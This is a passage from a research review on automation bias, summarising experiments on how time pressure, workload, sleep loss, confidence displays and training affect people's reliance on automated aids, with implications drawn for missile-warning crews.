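The experiment shows that experienced professionals, working in their own field, give an aid more weight when time is short. It is weaker evidence of how often a crew would accept a false alarm, because a pathologist can move part of the way towards the AI's number, while an operator has to call a track hostile or friendly. A shift of a few points would change that call only if the operator was already close to making the other one. The effect would matter more for a crew that reports how likely an attack is, because the aid could change that figure without anyone reversing a judgement.

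Rosbach and colleagues also caution that pathologists in hospitals feel pressure from the number of waiting cases, not from a countdown on each. In this respect the experiment is closer to missile warning than to medicine, since a warning crew does face a countdown on a single case. But the AI's predictions were highly accurate on only about half of the images, and pathologists see tumours routinely, whereas few warning crews have ever seen an attack.

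### Seconds and minutes

| Experiment | Shorter time | Longer time | Effect of the shorter time on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage images (Rieger and colleagues) | 5 s | 10 s | No change detected |
| Drone strikes (Salatino and colleagues) | 4 s | 15 s | Not measured directly |
| Uncrewed vehicles (Tatasciore and Loft) | 12 s | 25 s | People caught fewer of the aid's errors |
| Tumour cells (Rosbach and colleagues) | 10 s | No limit | More weight on the AI, but no more frequent commission errors |
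| Alien medicines (Swaroop and colleagues) | 41 s used | 76 s used | People followed bad advice more often when they saw it at once |
| Strike planning (Boussemart and colleagues) | 90 s to replan | 5 min for the whole plan | People called on the aid more often |

The aircraft studies don't belong in this comparison because their time limits, 7 and 10 seconds, changed along with how much of the aircraft was hidden. In the other experiments, people usually had a few seconds to make a single judgement, and never more than about a minute and a half, while a missile-warning crew has minutes.

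The absolute time may matter less than the share of the needed time that people get. In most of these experiments, the shorter time was about half the longer one or less. A crew with three minutes for a six-minute check might feel the same pressure as a screener with 5 seconds for an image that takes 10. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it over several minutes.

The findings about searching depend most on the time scale. With 5 seconds, a person can't look at the whole image, and each extra second reveals more of it. With several minutes, a crew can examine everything on the console more than once, and looking longer adds little. Further evidence then arrives in steps, as when a second radar picks up the track or another station answers a call. Losing two minutes may make almost no difference, or the crew may miss the one report that would have settled the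 question.

The laboratory finding that people stick to their first answer when they have little time to reconsider may also apply to crews that have a few minutes to decide. One person can change their mind quickly, but a crew also has to confer, agree and report upward within those minutes. If the crew forms a view early, these steps may leave it as little time to revise that view as participants had in the laboratory.

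The default when time runs out matters however long the time limit is. In Rieger's luggage experiment, an unanswered image counted as "no weapon", which may partly explain why people given 5 seconds missed more weapons. In a warning system, a crew that hesitates has in effect followed the aid if alarms are passed upward unless the crew objects in time, but has overridden it if alarms go no further until the crew confirms them.

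## Workload and fatigue

A crew with minutes to spare can still leave an alarm unchecked because its members are busy with other tasks or too tired to look properly. Workload is the total attention an operator's tasks demand, whereas time pressure cuts a single task short. A busy operator may have no deadline for checking the aid, but the radio call and the next track have to wait while they do it. Underload is the opposite condition, in which an operator watches a quiet console for hours with almost nothing to do. An early-warning crew may spend many watches in underload, then go straight into heavy workload when an alarm sounds.

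### Several tasks at once

When operators are short of attention, the task that an aid performs is the easiest to neglect, because it continues without them. Suppose software labels six radar tracks a minute and an operator needs five seconds to check each label against the raw data. If radio calls and other manual work take up 30 seconds of every minute, the operator can check all six labels. At 45 seconds they can check three, and at 60 seconds none, even if their opinion of the software hasn't changed. This would explain why participants in the 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues neglected their automated task only when they had other tasks, and why student pilots with a faulty aid missed failures only in busy periods.

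Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, tracked the eyes of 96 people who supervised three automated displays at once. The displays were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Each person worked under both low and high workload, and they detected fewer of the automation's failures when workload was high.

They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to the display where the mistake is visible, whereas a miss gives no sign that anything is wrong. The students in Dixon's gauge experiment overlooked false alarms more often than misses, but they had only one gauge to watch. Omission errors may therefore become the bigger danger as the number of displays grows.

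Participants looked at the three displays about equally, although the worst one made errors six times as often as the best. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people monitoring several aids tend to trust them as one system. Looking at them equally isn't necessarily a mistake, since the best pattern of checking in the flight-simulation model described earlier did not depend on reliability. But if trust does spread between aids on a console, an accurate aid could make a poor one beside it seem more credible.

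Busy people can check an automated aid less without trusting it more. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, summarises a 2018 flight-simulator experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues. When the main task, steering, became harder, participants looked less often at the gauges that the automation was monitoring and reported less trust in the automation. Their trust ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that they were checking it more carefully.

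Military pilots showed a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute trials, each aviator steered, managed fuel, answered radio calls and monitored systems. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped.

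The aviators rated their workload about 30% higher when they accepted a prompt than when they declined one. Neither their stated trust in the automation nor its reliability, which was 70% or 90%, predicted how much they used it. Using it improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier. The trials were probably too short for the aviators to learn which version was more reliable, and accepting help with steering is a smaller step than accepting that an aircraft is hostile. The experiment therefore shows that professionals accept more help when they are busy, but not that they accept more wrong judgements.

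Heavy workload can also lead people to ignore advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research showing that people take less of an algorithm's advice when it takes more effort to process. The paper argues that, for people who consider themselves experts, part of this effort is repeatedly deciding whether to trust the advice. A busy operator will probably do whatever takes the least effort. That means accepting a "hostile" label if one key press confirms it, but it may mean ignoring an aid that presents a page of reasons or raises many alarms that need checking. The busy student pilots often ignored the aid that was prone to false alarms.

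### Checking the aid after a night without sleep

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* that tired people checked an automated aid more, even though checking takes effort. They trained 32 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system that developed faults. A master alarm announced every fault, and an aid then named the cause. For half of the students the aid only gave the diagnosis, and for the other half it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The researchers told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

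Each student worked one session during the day and, a week before or after it, another between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer logged which ones each student opened. After 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions, the aid gave its first wrong one. Half of the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

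| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Sleepiness alone could explain the extra three seconds, but it would not make the students open more readings. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that tired people know they are at risk of error and compensate by taking extra care. However, the students rated the night session as more effortful and were slower to answer a routine communication check. When the researchers removed the aid for the last part of the session, students whose aid had been carrying out the repairs had more trouble at night than by day.

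In the daytime logs, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven also checked less and less as the session went on. Their errors were mostly the weak form of automation bias, in which people never see the contrary evidence.

With 16 people in each group, the true difference between day and night could be much smaller than seven against one. The students also dealt with a fault every six or seven minutes, which helps a tired person stay engaged. And they knew the researchers were interested in how they coped with a night awake, which may have made them try harder than someone on a routine night shift.

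### Undersea threat detection over 24 hours

A later experiment, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), tested US military personnel who do this kind of work professionally. They searched sonar images of the sea floor for objects resembling real undersea threats, a task in which all had formal training. The researchers analysed data from 36 people after excluding five whose wakefulness they could not confirm.

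The aid drew a dashed circle around each object it flagged as suspicious, and participants accepted or rejected the cue. As in the fielded systems it imitated, some cues were wrong and some targets had no cue. Participants then classified the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They worked four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without caffeine or naps. Each person used the aid in every session except one of the first two. On a nine-point scale, average sleepiness rose from about 4 in the daytime to 8 on the last morning.

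| With the aid | Daytime session | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong calls (0.5 = not at all, 1 = perfectly) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

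Detection and use of the cues held steady, but people became worse at judging their own performance. Their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6 while their confidence in false alarms rose. The shift is modest and the statistical evidence for it is only moderate, but it matters because commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. A tired operator may be right as often as before but give the commander a less useful indication of which reports to doubt.

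The results don't show that the aid kept the detection rate steady. In the daytime, people found 79% of targets both with and without it, and nobody searched without it while tired. Smith and colleagues attribute the stability mainly to expertise, because trained personnel in their earlier study also kept up their performance overnight without an aid. The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the decline caused by fatigue. The fall in trust could also come from longer experience of the aid's mistakes rather than fatigue.

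Participants accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong cues. Automation bias probably doesn't account for all of these errors, because participants marked harmless objects at about the same rate without the aid.

Being awake for 20 hours or more did not make people defer to the aid more in either sleep study, but the studies differ on whether it made them more careful. In the life-support task, checking was a separate action that students could do more often if they were worried, whereas the sonar operators were already looking at the evidence when they saw the cue. Neither study shows how well tired people learn from an aid's mistakes. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that sleep-deprived people made poorer use of feedback about bad outcomes, so a tired crew might be slow to notice that its aid had started to fail.

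### Long watches

People can lose attention while still awake. During the Second World War, radar operators became much less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *The Watching*, a review of the research, the decline was greatest when signals were brief, faint, simple and rare. In a classic experiment published in 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report when it made a double jump, and their attention also declined.

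*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a simulated drone mission in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about 32 minutes. It also describes the argument of the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues that automation makes this decline more likely, however good the displays are, because it changes the operator's job from controlling to only watching.

Monotonous monitoring is also demanding. Participants in a Canadian defence experiment, *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (2014), rated it as both stressful and high in workload. In *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman describe five studies that used ultrasound and light to measure blood flow to the brain. The speed of blood flow fell over the watch along with performance. An operator who has only been watching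 may therefore be tired by the time an alarm sounds.

*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* studied monitoring that requires judgement more than sharp eyesight. Over time, people's attention lapsed more often and they became less inclined to guess that a signal was present, but their processing of the information became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, and the effect on people's answers was modest. Judging whether a track is hostile may therefore decline less over time than spotting a faint blip.

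OGHFA's *Attention and Vigilance*, an aviation briefing note, reports that air traffic controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 minutes of rest than when they alternated 60 with 60, especially at night. Both schedules have the same total working time, so the length of each unbroken stretch seems to matter.

### When an alert does the watching

An automatic alert should remove much of this problem, because the crew does not have to notice the first sign of a threat. The NORAD operators in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau et al., 1995) had to spot each aircraft entering Canadian airspace on a display. *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (University of Cincinnati, 2003) reports that warning people of a coming signal helped them in a simulated watch, but only if the warnings were very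 reliable.

The alert doesn't help with threats that the system misses. Somebody still has to watch the raw data to catch those, and a reliable system gives them little reason to. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure.

When the system does report a threat, the difficulty is verifying it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how operators who have only been supervising can struggle to understand the source of a failure and choose the right action. The life-support experiment is direct evidence that an alarm doesn't guarantee a proper check. The alarm announced every fault, so nobody had to watch for one, yet 7 of the 16 well-rested students accepted the wrong diagnosis. But those students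 had handled dozens of alarms in the previous hours, so the experiment cannot show how people verify the first alarm after weeks without one.

Tired people may also need longer to verify an alarm. The sleepless students took about three seconds longer than they did by day, and *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* reports that working controllers slowed down to protect their accuracy. A crew can slow down only if the warning comes early enough, and neither of the two sleep-loss experiments with automated aids tested tired participants under a deadline for each decision.

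## What the aid says about its own confidence

A crew that cannot check every alert has to choose which ones to check, and an aid can help by displaying information about the quality of its output. If software labels a radar track hostile, the display could give the software's overall reliability, such as having been right on 75% of tracks. The aircraft studies did this loosely by describing an adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The display could instead give a confidence for that one label, such as 60%, or the reasons for it, such as a missing transponder signal and a steep descent.

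### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. Of 100 alerts marked 90%, 90 should be right. If only 70 are, an operator who takes the figure at face value will accept too many.

Calibrated confidence figures don't always help an operator decide which labels to check. If the software is right on 75% of tracks and marks every label 75%, its figures are calibrated but give the operator no reason to check one label before another. Suppose instead that it marks half of 100 labels 90% and the other half 60%, and is calibrated at both levels. Then 5 of the labels marked 90% are wrong, and 20 of those marked 60%. An operator with time to check only 50 labels would reach 20 errors by checking the ones marked 60%, but only 12 or 13 on average by choosing at random.

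### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied overall reliability with a simulated combat identification device for soldiers on foot. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the Canadian defence project that included their work. In the real device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a friendly soldier's helmet transponder replies. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply can mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

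To measure reliance, the researchers compared each participant's response criterion with the best possible one. In an invented example, half of the soldiers a participant meets are enemies, and a friend's transponder fails to answer one time in four. Out of 200 soldiers, 100 enemies and 25 friends give no answer, so 80% of the soldiers who don't answer are enemies. A participant who knows this should need less visual evidence before shooting. If the participant's sensitivity (d′) is 2 and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion falls from 0 without the device to −0.69 when the device gets no answer. A criterion that stays near 0 shows too little reliance on the device, and one that falls to −1.2 shows too much.

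Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but beliefs about reliability did not correlate highly with reliance. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a later experiment from the same project, a graphic that faded as reliability fell increased participants' sensitivity. Participants also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the display showed the two separately.

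These results are good evidence for telling operators an aid's true reliability. But the researchers set that reliability themselves, so they knew it exactly. An army has only the reliability measured in trials, and mud, jamming or an ally with different equipment could make that figure wrong in combat.

### Confidence case by case

Knowing an aid's overall reliability does not help an operator decide whether a particular alert is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, suggested that this partly explains automation bias. They gave pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and others saw a continually updated graph of its confidence. Those with the graph were less prone to automation bias.

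The experiment's design made the confidence graph unusually useful, because the aid was right 89% of the time when the graph showed high confidence and only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Many pilots therefore rejected all low-confidence advice, which improved their accuracy even though a quarter of that advice was correct. A designer who knew that an aid's low-confidence advice was wrong this often would do better to fix the aid than to display its confidence.

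Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested more realistic labels. Their 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, comparing travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allowing for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of missions. Students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right. About half of the students also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. They had learned in training that advice marked "highly confident" was right 90% of the time and advice marked "somewhat confident" 60% of the time.

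| | Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% | 11.3 s |
| Students with labels | 89% | 72% | 11.1 s |
| Advice marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 12.0 s |
| Advice marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 10.3 s |

The labels made no overall difference, although students clearly used them. They accepted "highly confident" advice faster and more often than "somewhat confident" advice. They accepted 36% of the wrong advice marked "highly confident" and 26% of the wrong advice marked "somewhat confident". The labels changed how readily students agreed, but not their sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Because the two labels appeared equally often, the shifts roughly cancelled out.

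The labels also added little to what the students could work out themselves. In practice missions without the aid, they chose correctly 83% of the time. On missions with a "highly confident" recommendation, they were right about 88% of the time, and would have been right 90% of the time if they had always accepted it.

Confidence figures may help operators more when they have no time to work the problem out themselves. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, improved performance in experiments where participants had a second task. Their own students had only one task, and other single-task experiments also found no benefit. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, and an aid's certainty did not help them, whether shown as a rating, a ratio or a percentage. *Communicating Uncertainty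 in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes the wider research as mixed, and cites a study in which a confidence percentage had little effect on people who also knew the model's overall accuracy.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

The students in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment did better when they could see how the aid reached its advice. Each student used a plain display for half of the missions, which showed only how much importance the aid gave to travel time, fuel and discovery. For the other half, a fuller display also charted the aid's score for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account. With the fuller display, a student could notice, for instance, that the aid had left out a storm on one vehicle's route.

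With the fuller display, the hit rate rose from 86% to 91%, sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7. But the correct rejection rate rose only from 72% to 73%. Nearly all the gain came from accepting more correct advice, and students became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that a fuller display may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. They cite a 2021 experiment in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

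*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of task that also varied the aid's reliability. In it, 193 people each completed 120 missions, with up to a minute per mission, using an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers described the aid to them only as "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. To score a hit, participants had to accept correct advice and also judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate.

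| | 65% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, both displays | 88% | 93% |
| Correct rejection rate, fuller display | 76% | 65% |
| Time for a correct decision, both displays | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |

The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. With the plainer display, people rejected correct advice more often when it came from the less reliable aid, and the fuller display removed that difference. It therefore reduced algorithm aversion in the loose sense that most experiments use.

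The fuller display did not reduce commission errors with the more reliable aid. Participants who had it rejected 65% of that aid's wrong advice, about the same as the 67% among those with the plainer display. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people did not look closely at the reasoning of an aid that was usually right, which fits the argument that a better aid's errors are harder to catch. The fall from 76% with the less reliable aid to 65% is only suggestive, because the 90% reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only about 12 missions, not all of which led to a wrong recommendation.

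Students in both experiments could see the raw data next to the aid's calculations, so they could notice if a storm was missing from the calculations. A warning crew might not have that advantage. If a faulty radar supplies both the aid and the crew's display, the aid's reasons will match what the crew sees and may make a false alarm more convincing.

### Too little weight and too little effort

Some people neglect an aid's confidence figures and also make less effort because of them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports this from an online experiment run in 2024. In its first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with a link to a Google search and a small payment for each correct answer. Beside each statement they saw a calibrated probability that it was true, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then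 a leading model.

People with this help were right on 73.5% of statements, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. When the AI's figure was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge and searches helped. But when the figure was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers fitted a formula for how people combined the two sources:

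odds that the statement is true = (odds from the AI)^b × (odds from the person's own information)^c

If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, both powers should be 1, which means multiplying the two odds together. If the AI's figure is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and the person's own search points to 20%, or 4 to 1 against, the combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour, or about 69%.

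| | Power on the AI's odds (b) | Power on own odds (c) | Resulting chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal combination | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Radiologists in an earlier study | 0.26 | 0.87 | 35% |

The fact-checker overrides the AI's verdict where an ideal reasoner would accept it. Yet people also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its stated confidence was 50%. These findings are compatible because the AI's confidence first affects how hard a person looks for evidence, and the person then weighs whatever they found against that confidence. People can overrate the evidence from a hasty search as easily as from a thorough one, so they can override correct advice after barely checking it.

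The loss of effort did little harm in this experiment. Seeing the AI's figure lowered the accuracy of people's own information by about 2.7 percentage points when the AI was confident that a statement was false, and had a negligible effect in other cases. Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

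The radiologists instead gave their own readings roughly the right weight but gave the AI far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves. If so, an experienced warning crew would be more like the radiologists than the amateurs, and training its members to doubt their own judgement would be the wrong remedy.

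In the second stage of the experiment, people were about as accurate with a three-level confidence signal (72.5% correct) as with the exact percentage (72.3%). A console that has to be read in seconds might therefore lose little accuracy by showing confidence in three bands. The most accurate arrangement, at 74.9%, let the AI decide alone whenever it was confident and gave people the remaining cases. The benefit of involving people appears smaller with newer models. An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates that this arrangement would beat GPT-5.6 Sol working alone by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. These comparisons treat every mistake as equally bad, so they don't justify letting a warning system act alone on a confident report of an attack.

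### Confidence in an attack that has never happened

Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI's figures by sorting about 42,000 statements into 200 groups by the model's raw score and taking the share of true statements in each group. This method requires many cases with known answers. No such set of cases exists for large nuclear missile attacks, because none has occurred. If a warning system displays a 90% chance of attack, nobody can check it by collecting 100 alarms marked 90% and counting the real ones. The 67% risk estimate shown in one simulated nuclear crisis cannot be checked this way either.

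Testers can instead check the quantities that should determine such a figure, starting with the false-alarm rate. Peacetime provides plenty of data on that rate, but less than one might hope. In the invented example from the discussion of rare attacks, the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000 per shift, and the crew's system detects 99% of attacks. Suppose that system has run for 10,000 eight-hour shifts, or about nine years, without a false alarm.

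| True false-alarm rate per shift | Chance of no false alarm in 10,000 shifts | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 50% |

The clean record makes the lowest rate more plausible but does not rule out the others, so this evidence cannot settle whether the display should show 9% or 50%. Testers could narrow the range by replaying years of recorded sensor data through the system and adding faults, such as a failed radar or a corrupted data link, to see which ones trigger an alarm.

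The detection rate is harder to establish. Missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks supply real sensor data with known answers, and simulations can combine them into larger raids. However, an attacker might jam or destroy sensors first, and a simulation includes only the tactics its designers thought of. Testers can at least check that the aid's confidence falls when its input is unlike anything in its past data. If the confidence stays at 99% while a sensor is sending bad data, operators are better off without the figure.

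No test can establish the prior probability of a real attack. A confidence figure learned from exercises reflects how often attacks occur in those exercises, where they are common. If half of the exercises contained an attack, an alarm marked 99% means odds of 99 to 1. With a real prior of 1 in 100,000, the same sensor data would mean about a 0.1% chance of attack. A safer display would show the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to people who know the political situation.

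## Training and experience

A confidence display can show operators which alerts to check, but they still need to know how to check them and make the effort to do so. Instructors could teach a crew to judge radar tracks without the aid, explain how the aid works and how reliable it is, warn that people tend to rely too much on such aids, or run exercises in which the aid fails. Experiments suggest that these four kinds of training have different effects.

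### Skill without the aid

An operator who can't interpret the raw data has nothing to compare the aid's advice with, so skill at the task ought to help. The West Point cadets, for example, were better than the public at recognising aircraft and followed wrong advice less often. But skilled people still accept wrong advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in the simulated life-support system from their sleep-loss experiment. The students trained in one session of four and a half hours, and all of them passed a test at the end.

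On the second day, 14 students worked without help and 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. As in the sleep-loss experiment, the researchers warned the aided students to check its diagnoses. In the main part of the experiment, the aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis probably had the skill to reject it.

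Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to spot the aid's mistake. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they had noticed a conflict. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual, and Manzey and colleagues suspected that they had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

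Professional pilots made a similar mistake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on pilots who flew simulated flights in computerised cockpits where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Teaching operators which readings to open would not have helped the four students who opened them all. Asking operators to state what the raw data show before they confirm the aid's label might help more, because it would make them take in the data, but these experiments did not test that.

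Working with an aid can also stop people from improving. Near the end of Manzey's first experiment, all the students managed faults by hand again. Those whose aid had only given advice kept the oxygen level within its limits better than they had before using the aid, while those whose aid had also carried out the repairs did slightly worse than before. No group got worse at diagnosing faults, perhaps because checking the aid's diagnoses was good practice.

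### Professionals and novices

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, compared 37 student pilots in the French military with 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators who had flown real close-air-support missions, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops. On each of 64 trials, participants read a description of a target and saw two satellite images that both matched it. One image came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an AI-equipped drone. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had five seconds to choose an image.

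| Stated reliability | Choice | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable | Controller's image | 76% | 89% |
| AI more reliable | AI's image | 63% | 72% |
| Both equal | Controller's image | 60% | 71% |

The operational aircrew chose the more reliable source more often than the students did, whichever source it was. They also preferred the human when the two were equally reliable. The researchers had expected the opposite from older and more experienced people. The students also leaned toward the human, and the 11-point difference between the groups could be due to chance.

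Marchand and colleagues' experiment could not really support their conclusion that automation bias was absent, because neither image was the right answer. They chose each pair so that both images were equally likely to be picked, and the participants had no further evidence to check. The results therefore show which source aircrew prefer, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. The experiments with Israeli personnel had a similar limitation. The operational aircrew were also 14 years older on average and had worked with such controllers, so age, general expertise and familiarity could each explain their preference.

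Experiments in which automation gives wrong advice or misses events have had mixed results on whether experience protects against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI advice made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the less experienced were more likely to follow it. But an earlier study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. One possible reason is that experienced people are more skilled at the task, which helps them reject wrong advice, but also more used to automation that usually works, which might make them less suspicious when it gives no alert.

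### Warnings and prompts

Skitka tested warnings on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, using the same joystick, gauges and map as in her earlier monitoring experiment. The aid again gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. The students again learned that it could make mistakes, but the rest of their training differed.

| What the training added | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
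|---|---|
| Students can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| Students must check them | 3.31 (55%) |
| Students must check them, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error as a result | 2.59 (43%) |

Only explaining automation bias to students clearly reduced commission errors, and students who received the explanation still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect, and neither did working in pairs.

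None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, even though the warned students had learned about them too. This is likely because a wrong instruction gives a warned person something specific to check, but when the aid misses an event, the person has to keep watching the gauges without a prompt.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a very different task. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to pick five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening the applicants' detailed pages. Those who read that such systems make errors did more checking than those who received only basic instructions. They also rated their own decisions more highly, which is weak evidence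 that they chose better applicants. Across all groups, participants who spent more time on the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants.

The warning also explained how the dashboard calculated its scores, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of understanding the aid from the effect of knowing that it makes mistakes. The combat identification study discussed earlier is better evidence for teaching people about an aid, since telling participants the aid's true reliability led them to rely on it appropriately. Neither experiment tested whether adding a detailed technical explanation helps people more than an accurate reliability figure alone.

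### Holding people responsible

Another group in Kupfer's experiment read that European data protection law made them responsible for the selection, that they had to check the dashboard's assessment, and that they would later be asked about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible than the other groups but did not check more than people who got only the basic instructions. Together with Skitka's result for students who were told they must check, this suggests that an order to check has little effect unless people also learn why checking is worthwhile.

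The evidence from flight simulations is mixed. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions showed less automation bias. In the study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposed accountability made no significant difference. The researchers found only in a later analysis that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling other pilots that they are accountable would not make them check.

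Professional pilots are already accountable for their decisions, so asking them to justify those decisions in an experiment may have little added effect. The same is probably true of officers on a warning crew.

### Practice in which the aid fails

Manzey and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), which compared warnings with experience. Twenty-four people learned to manage the life-support system with a diagnostic aid. All of them knew the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. Even they did not always check fully, and about one in five of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

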